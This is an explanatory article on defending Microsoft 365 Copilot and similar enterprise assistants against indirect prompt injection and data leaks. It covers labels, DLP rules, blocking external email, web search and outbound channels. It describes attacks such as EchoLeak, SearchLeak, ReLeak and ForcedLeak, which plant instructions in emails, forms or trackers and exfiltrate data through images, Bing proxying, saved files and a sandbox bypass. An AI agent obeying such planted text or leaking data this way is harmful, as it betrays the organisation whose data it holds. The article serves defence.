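Files that users upload directly into a prompt are another gap. According to *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Information security and compliance, 2026), Microsoft has announced scanning for them, but uploaded and linked files remain unscanned until the preview arrives. Most of the features announced at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference, are due to enter preview in January 2027.

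These gaps matter because the same information often exists in several forms. For example, directors may have discussed a takeover price in a Teams chat before anyone put it in a labelled board paper. The rule would block the paper, but an attacker could still try to get the price from the chat.

### How label coverage limits the benefit

If 60% of an organisation's sensitive files carry the right label, a label-based DLP rule can block Copilot from at most those 60%, and the other 40% stay open to it. Bertram notes that in a library with no labelled files, the rule has nothing to match.

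A label-based data-loss-prevention rule blocks only items that carry a label it names. A company can quickly reach 100% labelling by marking every new document "General" by default, but a rule that blocks "Confidential" items would stop no more than before. The useful figure is the share of sensitive items that carry a blocked label. Staff could estimate this by reading a random sample of contracts, personnel files and board papers and checking each label. If 120 of 200 sensitive items had a blocked label, the estimate would be 60%, give or take about seven percentage points.

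Even that figure can overstate the protection, because an attacker usually wants a fact rather than a particular file. Suppose the takeover price appears in three documents, and each independently has a 60% chance of carrying the right label. Copilot can then still read at least one of them with a probability of about 78% (1 − 0.6³). With 95% coverage, the probability falls to 14%. Labels on real copies aren't independent, since a team may label all of its drafts or none depending on how careful it is, but duplicates generally help the attacker.

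The share of files labelled can also understate the benefit of labelling, if the labelled files are the ones that would do the most damage in a leak. A company should therefore label its most sensitive collections first, as with permissions.

Organisations can get more of their content labelled by setting a default label or by requiring employees to choose one before they save a file or send an email. Microsoft warns that without training, both can produce inaccurate labels. A hurried employee can pick the first label on the list just to dismiss the prompt. Microsoft also says that deployments have been noticeably less effective when users had more than five main labels. Employees can lower a label later, although by default they have to give a reason.

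Documents that Copilot creates would reduce label coverage if they started without labels. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest label in the data it used, according to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026). In Kusenberg's demonstration, a report about a fictional acquisition was marked "Highly Confidential" without his choosing a label. The inherited label helps later rules that check the document, but it doesn't stop Copilot from reading the sources.

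### Automatic labelling and its errors

Staff cannot realistically label millions of old files by hand, but Purview can label them automatically. It searches for sensitive information types and applies the label an administrator has linked to them. Under limits that Microsoft was rolling out in November 2026, it can label 500,000 files per tenant per day, so a backlog of 20 million matching files would take 40 days. An administrator can first simulate a policy on up to 20 million files to see what it would label.

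Automatic labelling works best on sensitive material with a recognisable form, such as card numbers, which have a fixed length and a check digit. A memo proposing to close a factory may contain no such pattern, even though it may be worth far more to an attacker. File formats also limit automatic labelling. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros noted in 2025 that automatic policies could label only Office files and PDFs, which left out video recordings of Teams meetings.

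False alarms also cause problems, and they can outnumber correct matches when sensitive files are rare. A hypothetical tenant might have a million files, of which 20,000 are sensitive. If automatic labelling caught 90% of the sensitive files but also marked 5% of the harmless ones, it would correctly label 18,000 files, miss 2,000 and wrongly label 49,000. Nearly three quarters of the files that Copilot then had to skip would be harmless. Employees would soon ask the administrator to loosen the policy, which would probably let more sensitive files through.

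An organisation's error rates depend on its documents and the patterns it uses, so it needs to measure them by checking samples from a simulation. It should read some unmatched files as well as matched ones, to find what the policy missed. The rates can also change without the organisation doing anything. The blog Information security and compliance warns that Microsoft's improvements to its built-in information types will change what existing policies match, and recommends retesting those policies.

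Microsoft is also planning a DLP rule that depends less on labels. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026), the rule would keep unlabelled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Microsoft's software had already classified their contents as sensitive. It would not cover unlabelled items whose sensitive contents the software had not detected. Microsoft estimates a January 2027 release.

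### The confidential-email fault of early 2026

In January 2026, Copilot Chat was summarising emails marked confidential even where a DLP rule should have prevented it. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. In service advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) found no sign that other folders were affected.

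Those two folders can hold a lot of sensitive information. Sent Items contains whatever the user has told other people in confidence, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that the exposed messages presumably included whole threads, with the emails the user had answered.

Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. On 10 February it said the fix was still spreading through its systems and that it expected to finish by the 24th. The fault therefore lasted at least 20 days for some customers, including 13 days before the advisory. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros asked whether the error had always existed or a later change had introduced it, which would determine how long the emails had been exposed.

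TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reported in February that Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations were affected. A notice about the fault appeared on an IT support site for NHS staff in England. The NHS told the BBC that no patient information had been exposed, according to TahawulTech.

Microsoft told ITPro that it had fixed the problem with a configuration update for customers worldwide (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). It said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". It also acknowledged that Copilot had not behaved as intended, since it is designed to exclude protected content.

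Microsoft's point about access is fair with regard to colleagues, since Copilot showed users emails that they had written themselves. It is much less reassuring about prompt injection, where an attacker uses the victim's own permissions. A DLP rule is meant to keep Copilot away from certain content even when the user is allowed to read it. The rule had stopped doing so for these two folders, so the policies remained intact only in the sense that customers' settings hadn't changed.

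Encryption would have done little to protect mail in these folders. A sender who encrypts her own message keeps the EXTRACT usage right, so her Copilot may still quote it. The DLP rule was therefore the main barrier for ordinary encrypted mail that the user had written, and it failed in the folders where such mail collects.

### Whether labels are a deterministic defence

A label rule can be deterministic, like hiding a site from search, but the guarantee for any particular document depends on several conditions:

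1. The document carries a label that the rule names.
2. Its type, age and location fall within the rule's coverage.
3. The user is in the rule's scope, and the rule is in enforcement mode.
4. The assistant she is using applies the rule, which Channel Agent does not.
5. Microsoft's code carries out the check correctly.

The first condition is usually probabilistic because it depends on hurried employees and imperfect pattern matching. An administrator can check the next three in advance. The customer can't control the fifth, which is the one that failed in January 2026. The rule is deterministic for a given document if all five conditions hold, but across a company it is closer to a probabilistic control whose success rate can't exceed the label coverage.

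The fault also shows the weakness of relying on one company for both the assistant and its restrictions. Microsoft runs the mailbox, Copilot and the DLP rule, so a single coding error in its service could remove the protection while every setting the customer could see still looked correct. A writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, who covers these controls professionally, didn't notice that his own tenant was affected until a reader commented.

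Customers can't inspect Microsoft's code, but they can test Copilot's behaviour. After the fix, the same author sent a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an email but couldn't disclose the contents. An administrator could keep similar test messages in several folders, including Sent Items and Drafts, and ask Copilot about them every day. A daily test would probably have revealed the January fault within a day of its reaching the test account. However, this method can only find failures in places where someone has put a test message.

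A company can use Double Key Encryption for the few documents that would do the most damage if leaked. This protection doesn't depend on Microsoft's software reading a label correctly, because a fault in Copilot's label check wouldn't give Microsoft the customer's key. But employees can't use Copilot on those documents at all, which is tolerable for a handful of takeover plans but not for most of a finance department's work.

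## Keeping outside email and documents away from the copilot

Sensitivity labels protect a company's secrets by limiting what a copilot may read based on how secret it is, but the email that begins a zero-click attack usually contains no secrets. It is dangerous because the copilot reads it. An organisation can reduce that danger through trust by origin, which means limiting what the copilot may read based on who wrote it.

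### Secrecy and origin

Computer scientists have long treated the secrecy and origin of data as separate properties. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which proposes a way to restrict AI agents, gives data a confidentiality label, recording who may see it, and an integrity label, recording which sources influenced it. Confidentiality rules stop secrets from flowing out to the wrong people, and integrity rules work in the opposite direction, stopping unreliable material from flowing in and affecting important actions. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, traces this relationship to work by Denning in 1976 and Biba in 1977.

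One label can't show both whether a document is secret and whether the copilot can trust it. A supplier's confidential price list, for example, should be labeled "Confidential" because the company has to keep it secret. But an outsider wrote it and could have planted instructions in it, so the copilot should treat it with suspicion even when the person asking is allowed to read it.

When a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). David C, who wrote the post, credits the principle to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. A company wouldn't give a random outsider access to its privileged tools, so it shouldn't give that access to a model that is reading the outsider's email.

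If an answer draws on text from several people, the strict version of the principle leaves the copilot only the privileges they all share. Suppose the finance director's copilot retrieves a board paper and a stranger's email for the same answer. The stranger can't open the board paper, so the copilot shouldn't use the two together. Copilot combined such material in EchoLeak. In the technical write-up that Willison discussed, Aim Labs similarly argues that an "underprivileged" email from outside shouldn't be able to draw on privileged internal data.

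The principle becomes very restrictive when applied to colleagues. The finance director's copilot would drop to a trainee's permissions whenever it read a message from the trainee, and she would soon stop using it. A more workable compromise is to distinguish only between content from inside the organization and content from outside it.

A vendor can reduce a copilot's privileges once it has read outside text, as research designs like FIDES do. Customers can't add this control to Copilot themselves, but they can keep outside text from reaching it. Microsoft now offers a setting that does this for email.

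### Microsoft's rule for external email

The setting is a DLP rule that has been in preview since June 2026 and is off by default. It applies to emails from people outside the organisation, and an administrator chooses which employees it covers. According to Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), the rule stops Copilot from referring to those emails, summarising them or using them for grounding. Employees still receive the emails and can read them.

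The service decides whether an email is external by comparing the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) with the tenant's accepted domains, the ones the organisation has set up for its own mail. Asböck notes that it doesn't inspect the content. A message from gmail.com therefore counts as external even if an employee sent it to herself from a private account.

The rule depends on the domain an email came from, so an attacker can't evade it by rewording the message. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's injection classifier because of how the researchers had worded it. A domain rule is deterministic for the emails it covers. It also avoids the main weakness of label rules, which is that they rely on employees to mark content.

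According to Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email*, the rule also stops Copilot from using external email already in mailboxes once it takes effect, so an email planted months earlier becomes useless to the attacker. The label rule for email, by contrast, doesn't cover messages sent before 2025. The article also warns that employees may suddenly get different answers to a question they have asked before.

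Its author tested the rule with a message from Google about payments. With the block in place, Copilot could no longer find the message, although it was still in his inbox. This shows that the rule works in the simplest case, but not whether it would stop a sender who is trying to get around it.

According to Microsoft (2026), the rule covers Copilot, Copilot Chat, and agents that customers build in Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for making custom assistants) and publish to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The entry doesn't mention agents published elsewhere, such as on a company's website, so administrators should assume that those agents can still read outside mail until a test shows otherwise.

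Microsoft has twice postponed the start of worldwide general availability, first from late July 2026 to late January 2027 and then, on 6 November, to June 2027. It gave no reason for the second delay. Before that delay, Office 365 IT Pros guessed that the long preview would let Microsoft measure how well the rule works and fix minor problems. Customers can use the preview in the meantime, but they should expect its behaviour to change.

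### What customers could exclude before June 2026

The preview arrived a year after the disclosure of EchoLeak, and Microsoft currently plans the general release for two years after the disclosure. Microsoft had planned something similar much earlier. *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat* (Ferreira, 2025) reproduces a roadmap entry from April 2025, when Microsoft knew about EchoLeak but the public did not. XPIA is Microsoft's abbreviation for indirect prompt injection. In the entry, Microsoft promised that administrators could choose which emails Copilot used, giving "deterministic protection" against attacks from unfamiliar domains. It planned a preview for May 2025 and a release for June.

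It is doubtful that customers could configure Copilot to ignore external emails before May 2026. Aim Labs' accounts conflict on this. Its question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, states that organisations could do so, but its technical write-up states that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim had a commercial reason to play down customers' existing settings, but the write-up is more believable because Microsoft presented the control it announced in May 2026 as new.

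During this period, Microsoft released the label rule for email, which it listed as launched by September 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). The rule let a company keep Copilot away from its own labelled messages but not from an attacker's email, which arrives without the company's label. For about a year after EchoLeak, customers could apparently hide some of what an attacker wanted but had no dependable way to exclude mail by sender.

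### Where the sender check goes wrong

The rule uses an email address as a stand-in for the author, but the two don't always match, so it sometimes blocks people the company trusts. Large groups often run several tenants, for instance after a merger, and Microsoft lets them link up to five as a "multitenant organisation". Office 365 IT Pros reports that the rule still treats mail from linked tenants as external. If a head office turned the rule on, Copilot's answers would leave out emails from subsidiaries in those tenants.

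Letting an attacker's text through is a more serious error. The published description of the check, which looks only at the sender's domain, implies that it will do so in at least these cases:

- **Quoted text.** When a support agent forwards a customer's complaint to a colleague, the new message has an internal sender but contains the customer's words. The agent's own reply in Sent Items may contain them too.
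- **A hijacked account.** An attacker who has taken over a colleague's mailbox sends from an accepted domain.
- **Web forms.** Many company websites email the contents of a contact form to staff from one of the company's own addresses, although a stranger typed the text.
- **Support tickets.** A ticketing system that sends from the company's domain has the same problem as a web form. If it sends from its supplier's domain instead, the rule will also block updates that colleagues wrote.

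Text quoted in replies and forwards matters most because it is so common. The attacker now needs an employee to reply to or forward the email, which prevents zero-click attacks in which nobody has opened it. But support agents reply to strangers as part of their job, and a planted email can look like an ordinary complaint.

A company that trusts all its employees equally is more exposed when an account is hijacked. An intruder who steals a trainee's password can open only the trainee's files. But if he emails the finance director from that account, Microsoft's rule lets the message through, and he can try to use her copilot to reach her files. The Willison and Bista principle would prevent this, because her copilot would have only the trainee's privileges while reading the message.

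A company can fix some of these cases, for example by having its web forms send from a separate domain that isn't on the tenant's accepted list, so that the rule catches their messages. It can do little about quoted text unless it asks staff to delete the original message from every reply, which few would remember to do.

Other cases need testing, because Microsoft's announcement refers to emails without settling how the rule treats them:

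| Case | Why the result is uncertain | A harmless test |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar invitations | They arrive by email, but Outlook also stores them as calendar entries | Send an invitation from outside with an invented project name in the description, then ask Copilot about the project |
| Guest chats | A guest writes in Teams, so there is no email for the rule to check | Have a guest mention an invented name in a chat, then ask about it |
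| Emails added by hand | An employee can attach a particular email to her prompt | Attach an external email and ask for a summary |
| Email attachments | Employees may save them to OneDrive, where they become ordinary files | Ask about an external attachment before and after saving it |
| Forged senders | A message may display an internal address although it came from outside | Ask the mail team to run a controlled test with a harmless message |

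Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists calendar invitations, along with emails and documents, as places where attackers can plant instructions, so invitations are worth testing early. Emails that users add by hand are less urgent. Microsoft's *New ways to include files and emails in prompts* describes how users can type a slash in the prompt box to find and include an email. An attacker would have to persuade the employee to choose the malicious email, so the attack would no longer be zero-click.

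### Documents written by outsiders

The external-email rule leaves SharePoint and OneDrive files available to the copilot, and Microsoft describes both services as trusted internal sources. Files are classified by where they are stored, regardless of who wrote them, so a job applicant's CV becomes internal when a recruiter saves it to the HR site. Attackers who can no longer get in by email may therefore turn to documents.

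A company can keep some outside documents away from Copilot with Restricted Content Discovery, a SharePoint setting that hides a site from Copilot's search. It could store CVs, suppliers' bids and other outside documents on separate sites and turn the setting on for them. Administrators usually use the setting to protect secrets, but it works equally well for files the company doesn't trust. Some risk would remain when a recruiter asked Copilot about an open CV.

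Labels are more awkward. An administrator could create a label called "External origin" and write a DLP rule that keeps Copilot away from files with that label. But a file can carry only one label, so the supplier's price list couldn't be both "Confidential" and "External origin". The company would need a combined label, which would give staff one more option to choose by mistake.

Neither method tracks text that somebody copies out of the original file. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can get lost when models paraphrase and combine their inputs. If a manager asks Copilot to turn five suppliers' bids into a memo, the result is an employee's internal document, although most of its content came from outsiders. Treating everything derived from outside text as untrusted would be safer, but it could stop an agent from doing much useful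 work. The copilot would be unable to use the memo or the budget based on it.

*PerMIT* identifies an even less direct route, in which outside text influences what a person types into the copilot. A manager who reads a misleading email may repeat its claims or requests in her own prompt. Rules about senders can't prevent this, because the copilot receives the prompt as a trusted user's words.

### What employees lose

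The external-email rule hardly affects a payroll clerk, since most of her work comes from colleagues. A salesperson, though, might get 80% of his useful mail from customers. If he wants Copilot to tell him what a customer asked for last month, the rule prevents it from using the customer's message. Lawyers also depend on letters from courts and opposing counsel, and support staff depend on complaints.

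An incomplete answer may be worse than no answer. Suppose a customer emails a salesperson on Monday to accept a price, and his reply quotes her message. On Wednesday she emails again to withdraw, and he hasn't replied yet. Copilot can't use either of her emails, but if it reads the quoted text in his reply, it will find the acceptance and miss the withdrawal. It could then report that the deal is agreed. Asböck shows that Copilot tells users when it has restricted information, which would give the salesperson some warning if the notice appeared here.

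An obvious remedy is a list of trusted outside senders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this kind of exception endorsement, meaning that the system treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, and says that authorising such exceptions securely is a longstanding problem. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a research system whose list includes every address at the user's company and several outside ones, such as those for technical support, a travel company's promotions and Netflix notifications. Lists like this tend to grow because each entry is convenient, but anyone who takes over a listed account can send the copilot instructions that it will treat as trusted.

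Companies can choose which employees Microsoft's rule covers, but the announcement doesn't describe a list of trusted senders. A company that doesn't want to block outside mail from every copilot therefore has to decide which employees' copilots will go without it.

### Covering everyone or only some employees

Office 365 IT Pros suggests limiting the rule to accounts that attackers are likely to target, such as executives' accounts. This exempts the sales team and protects the people with the widest access, but an attacker can still email someone the rule doesn't cover.

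In a hypothetical company of 500 people, ten executives can each open files that would do 100 units of harm if stolen. Another 15 people (assistants, finance managers and IT administrators) can each open 80 units' worth, and the remaining 475 employees can each open 20 units' worth. An attacker who knows the company targets the person with access to the most harmful files among those whose copilots still read outside email.

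| Employees covered by the rule | Employees who lose outside mail in Copilot | Most harm through one direct outside email |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 |
| Executives | 10 | 80 |
| Executives, assistants, finance managers and IT administrators | 25 | 20 |
| Everyone | 500 | 0 |

Covering only the executives reduces the worst case by a fifth. Adding the next 15 people reduces it by four fifths, with little effect on the rest of the company. Covering only IT administrators would leave the worst case at 100, because the executives would still be exposed. The zero in the last row applies only to direct emails that the rule catches. Quoted text and documents could still carry an attack.

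A limited block looks much weaker if the attacker emails employees at random. In that case, the average harm per employee is 23.4 units without the rule. It falls by about 9% if the rule covers the executives and by 19% if it covers all 25 people. A company that worries mainly about mass attacks would need to cover most of its staff.

Applying a limit to everybody and exempting the teams that depend on outside mail is safer than keeping a list of people to protect. A new finance manager is then protected from her first day, instead of only after somebody remembers to add her to the list. Exempting sales and support is reasonable if the company has also restricted their permissions so that their copilots can't reach much beyond their own customers' files.

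The general counsel is a harder case because she works with outside mail all day and can also open the company's most sensitive documents. Keeping her outside mail away from Copilot would make it much less useful to her. The company can instead flag the sites that hold its takeover plans and board papers, as it might for the finance director.

### Gemini and Slack

Google protects Gemini, the assistant in Google Workspace, mainly by trying to detect malicious content, which is a probabilistic control. Google says Gemini checks files for suspicious links or prompts before using them. It leaves out any messages or documents in which it finds a problem and tells the user that it has excluded content for security reasons.

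Workspace administrators can also write DLP rules for Gemini, but these restrict data according to how confidential it is. In an example from Google, an attacker plants instructions to obtain financial data through an automated process that can read both Gmail and Drive. A rule that blocks Drive files labelled "Financial" keeps the data out of reach, but the malicious email can still reach the model. Unlike Microsoft's rule, neither of these safeguards lets an administrator exclude a message simply because an outsider sent it.

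Slack's controls come closer to trusting content by its origin, although they sort it by channel. *Restrict AI access to certain channels canvases and lists* is Slack's guide to the setting, and Slack also documents a way for administrators to exclude many channels from Slack AI at once. A company could exclude the channels it shares with customers or suppliers, but it would have to identify them itself. Slack AI would also lose access to employees' messages in those channels.

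According to Slack's *Privacy Principles*, administrators can remove all files from AI search results, or only those hosted outside Slack, such as documents in Google Drive or SharePoint. The second option is easy to misread because it excludes files by where they are stored, not by who wrote them. If an administrator chose it, Slack AI would lose access to the company's own policies in SharePoint but could still read a stranger's PDF that an employee had uploaded to a channel.

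## Web search, links, images and other ways data can leave

A copilot that no longer reads outside email may still read untrusted text through web grounding, which lets it search the public web while it composes an answer. A web page can contain instructions planted by an attacker. The search queries also send text out of the company, so an attacker could use them to leak data.

Turning off web grounding closes one source of malicious instructions and one channel for data to leave, but attackers have others. In ReLeak's three attacks, the instructions arrived by email, and the data left through an image, a saved document and a program in the code sandbox. None used Copilot's web search, so turning it off would probably not have stopped them.

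A search query is also an awkward way to steal data, because it goes to Microsoft's Bing, where outsiders can't normally read it. An attacker gains more if the assistant opens a web page whose address contains the stolen data, because whoever runs the site can read the address. The outgoing requests in CoSnitch, the attack on Microsoft's consumer assistant, looked like ordinary page visits of this kind.

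### Choosing who can search the web

The Microsoft 365 setting is a policy named "Allow web search in Copilot", which an administrator can apply to the whole tenant or to particular users and groups. Microsoft's *Manage web searches in Copilot separately from optional connected experiences* announced it for early November 2024. Microsoft lists three options:

- web search on in both Copilot and Copilot Chat
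- web search off in both
- web search off in Copilot's Work mode, but on in its Web mode and in Copilot Chat

Web search is normally on if nobody configures the policy. It is off by default in the Government Community Cloud, a separate version of the service for US public bodies. It is also off in companies that have disabled "optional connected experiences", a broader set of online features, but disabling those affects several other parts of Microsoft 365.

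If the administrator allows web search, employees can turn it off for themselves, but they can't turn it on if the administrator has disabled it. In July 2026 Microsoft announced that the employee switch would move to Copilot's settings and cover more Copilot features. The switch is more a convenience than a defence, because few people will remember to turn search off before asking about something sensitive.

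The most interesting option for security turns web search off in Work mode but leaves it on in Web mode. Work mode draws on the company's mail and files, while Web mode draws on the public web. With this setting, an answer based on board papers can't also draw on a stranger's web page. Web mode still reads strangers' pages, but it should have little private data to leak.

The separation isn't perfect, because an employee can paste a contract into Web mode or copy text from a web page into a document that Copilot reads later. According to Microsoft's guidance on web search, Copilot Chat can't draw on a company's files and emails, but in the January 2026 fault it summarised confidential emails. Administrators should therefore test what each mode can open in their own tenant before relying on the separation.

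### What Copilot sends to Bing

According to Microsoft, when Copilot searches the web, it usually sends a query of a few words rather than the employee's whole question. It builds the query from terms that a web search might help with, and leaves out the user's name, the tenant's identity and complete files. It includes the full prompt only if the prompt is very short, such as "local weather". Text from a document can influence the query if the user has the document open in an app such as Word or refers to it in the prompt.

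In one of Microsoft's examples, an employee writes that her company is considering buying a firm called Fabrikam and asks for a financial summary. Copilot searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", which don't mention a purchase. In a less reassuring example, an employee asks a purely internal question about what a colleague decided on shipping a product. Copilot sends Bing the colleague's name and the subject of the decision, even though the web wouldn't have the answer.

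Microsoft promises not to use these queries for advertising or to train foundation models. But its standard data protection addendum doesn't cover them, and neither do its commitments on US health-privacy law (HIPAA) or on keeping European customers' data within the EU. A hospital might turn web search off for that reason alone.

### Blocking searches for sensitive prompts

A company can allow web search but use a DLP rule to block it for prompts that contain sensitive information. The administrator chooses which sensitive information types the rule covers, such as passport numbers or a project's code name. Copilot can still answer those prompts from internal data.

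Suppose a company has defined "Project Heron" as a sensitive term, and an employee asks how the price in Project Heron compares with recent deals. Under this rule, Copilot would answer from the company's own files without searching the web for other deals. Under Microsoft's stricter DLP rule for prompts, Copilot would refuse to answer.

Microsoft's *DLP to safeguard sensitive data from external web search* (2026) scheduled the preview for late March to late April 2026 and the general release for late May to late June, a month earlier than first planned. In August, Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention to safeguard sensitive information from external web search* (2026) listed the rule as rolling out to US government customers. An administrator must create the rule before it takes effect, and Microsoft warns that changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

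Like the stricter rule, this one checks only what the employee types, so it does little against a planted email. Text in such an email could cause Copilot to put confidential material from the company's mail or files into a search query, and the rule doesn't inspect those sources. To stop an attacker from misusing web search, the administrator has to turn it off for the people she wants to protect.

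### What answers lose without the web

Microsoft says web search improves Copilot's answers but gives no measurements. It says web search helps most with certain kinds of question, including those about specialised or emerging topics, current market data and travel plans. Turning it off would presumably affect a payroll team less than a team that follows competitors.

A company can use Copilot's logs to estimate how many answers would get worse if it turned off web search. Microsoft says that it records every query Copilot sends to the web and that administrators can link each query to the prompt behind it. If 1,200 of a department's 10,000 prompts led to a web search, turning search off would affect about 12% of answers at most. Staff could rerun 100 of those 1,200 prompts without web search and compare the results. If 30 answers were noticeably worse, roughly 3.6% of all the department's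 answers would be worse (0.12 × 0.30).

Every answer counts equally in that figure, though one wrong exchange rate in a bid could cost more than a hundred vague summaries. The figure also leaves out what employees do next. Someone who can't get market data from Copilot may paste the company's figures into a public chatbot and ask there.

### Which outbound channels a customer can close

Web search is one of the few outbound channels that a customer can switch off. Customers depend partly or wholly on the vendor to control most of the others.

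| Outbound channel | How data leaves | What the customer can do | What the vendor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The copilot sends a query or opens a page | Switch it off | Limit what queries contain |
| Images | The browser loads a picture automatically | Very little | Refuse to display outside images |
| Links | The user clicks | Warn staff and filter known bad sites | Remove untrusted links from answers |
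| Saved files | The vendor's servers process a document and contact an address in it | Very little | Stop its servers from contacting such addresses |
| Code sandbox | A program connects to an outside server | Leave the feature out of agents it builds | Enforce the network block |
| Connectors and tools | The copilot writes somewhere an outsider can read | Disconnect them or allow reading only | Restrict or confirm risky actions |
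| Agents | Through whatever tools and features they have | Limit who can use them and what they connect to | Enforce those limits |
| Added skills | A script supplied with the skill sends data out | Review skills before staff use them | Isolate the scripts |
| Covert signals | An outsider observes whether the assistant used a tool | Remove the tool | Make signals harder to observe |

Neither side can fully close the last channel while keeping a tool whose use outsiders can observe. Each observation reveals one bit, so 20 observations can distinguish more than a million possibilities, enough to identify a six-digit login code. An attacker would need to make all 20 reliably before the code expired, so images and direct connections are much more practical.

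A channel can be dangerous even if it carries little data. An image address can easily hold a login code or a password-reset link, which The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* identifies as the most urgent targets in SearchLeak because they often stay valid for several minutes.

### Images and links

Copilot's answers can include images and links. Vendors can deterministically stop images from carrying data out by refusing to display any from unapproved addresses. Microsoft says it did so after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an image flaw, and that it looks for variants whenever someone reports a new technique. It has also blocked "certain untrusted links". A link sends data out only if someone clicks it, but an employee who trusts Copilot may well click what looks like a source for its answer.

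SearchLeak got past Microsoft's image controls in two ways. Copilot converted dangerous formatting to plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The browser could load images only from listed sites, but the list included Bing. Bing has a feature that fetches images from other sites, so it could pass a request on to the attacker's server.

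ReLeak's image route also used Bing, but Antipov notes that it didn't need the one click that SearchLeak required. Microsoft apparently missed at least one closely related route when it searched for variants after SearchLeak.

### Saved files and the code sandbox

In ReLeak's saved-file route, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document, and Microsoft's servers sent the data out while processing it. The employee never had to open the file, so being cautious about strange documents did not protect her.

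The remaining route is the code sandbox, for which Microsoft had documented several safeguards. Each session runs on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), which the system deletes afterwards. These machines "don't allow any inbound or outbound traffic", and Microsoft scans the code for malicious behaviour as it runs. Cato's researchers still got past the network block through a flaw that Microsoft rated critical, according to Faisal, and that scored 8.6 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale.

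A customer would have had little chance of discovering this in advance. An administrator who asked Copilot to run a program that fetched a web page would probably have seen it fail, because the block worked against ordinary attempts. Testing can show that a control is switched on, but finding a way around this one took specialists and a set of AI agents. Customers who use the sandbox are relying on Microsoft to have built it correctly, and the documentation is evidence only of what Microsoft intended.

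The same code interpreter is available in agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools. Antipov reports that nobody has confirmed whether the ReLeak flaws extended to these agents. A company can leave the code interpreter out of an agent that doesn't need to run programs, such as one that answers questions about the holiday policy.

### Why network filters rarely help

Companies commonly filter employees' internet traffic, blocking known malicious sites and sometimes every site that isn't on an approved list. This works when an infected laptop contacts a criminal's server directly. But a copilot runs in the vendor's cloud, so the laptop may contact only the vendor.

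In ReLeak, Microsoft's servers made all the connections to the attacker, so a company's filter could have seen only the image route's request to Bing.

A company could in theory have stopped the image route by blocking Bing on every work device, but it would have had to do this before anyone had published the flaw, and employees would have lost a search engine. No filter on the company's own network could have stopped the other two routes without blocking Microsoft 365.

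Filters have the same problem with incoming links. SearchLeak began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and ThaiCERT warned that phishing protection and URL filters might not detect it. Companies that filter links by domain have good reason to allow Microsoft's, since employees use it all day.

A list of trusted addresses is only as safe as the least safe service at any of them. Bing, for example, is a legitimate service, but it will fetch an image from a criminal's server on request. EchoLeak had already exploited an approved Microsoft service that forwarded requests elsewhere. Varonis found the same weakness a year later in SearchLeak, and Cato's team found it in ReLeak. A short list of addresses that only supply the company's own images would be much safer, but Copilot's customers can't impose one.

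### Trusted addresses in Salesforce and Gemini

Salesforce gives its customers more control over web addresses by letting administrators keep a list of Trusted URLs. In September 2025 it began enforcing the list for Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, so that agents couldn't send output to any other address. The change followed ForcedLeak, an attack in which Noma Security, a company that sells AI security products, planted instructions in a web enquiry form and got Agentforce to send out customer records.

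The data in ForcedLeak also went to an approved address. Salesforce had left a domain on its approved list after the registration expired, and Noma's researchers bought the domain for $5. Administrators who keep a list of trusted addresses therefore have to check regularly that the company or a known supplier still owns each domain and that none of the domains forwards requests to other sites.

Google takes a stricter approach to images in Gemini. It says in its article on layered defences that Gemini doesn't display images from external addresses, so EchoLeak's image route doesn't work against it. This protects every customer without anyone having to maintain a list. Users don't get outside images in their answers, but that seems a minor loss for an assistant that mostly summarises emails and documents.

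### Connectors, agents and skills

A connector links a copilot to another application, such as a customer database or a project tracker. A connector that only lets the copilot read from the application adds private data and perhaps untrusted text, but no obvious way for data to leave. If the copilot can also write to the application, anyone who can read the application may receive stolen data. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that can write to public code repositories on GitHub.

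Data can also leave by routes less obvious than a public website. Suppose a manufacturer shares a project tracker with a supplier and lets an agent post updates to it. Someone at the supplier could plant a comment instructing the agent to include the manufacturer's cost estimates in its next update. If the agent complied, the supplier could read the estimates in the tracker. All the traffic would go to an approved application, through an account the manufacturer had set up.

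Customers have more control over connected applications than over other outbound channels. They can disconnect an application, give the copilot read-only access, or keep an agent that reads sensitive files separate from one that writes to shared systems. Read-only access is often enough, since most questions about a project tracker can be answered without adding an entry. But administrators have to consider an agent's tools together. If an agent can read the finance director's mailbox and post to a supplier's tracker, an attacker could use it to steal data, even if each connection looked harmless when somebody approved it.

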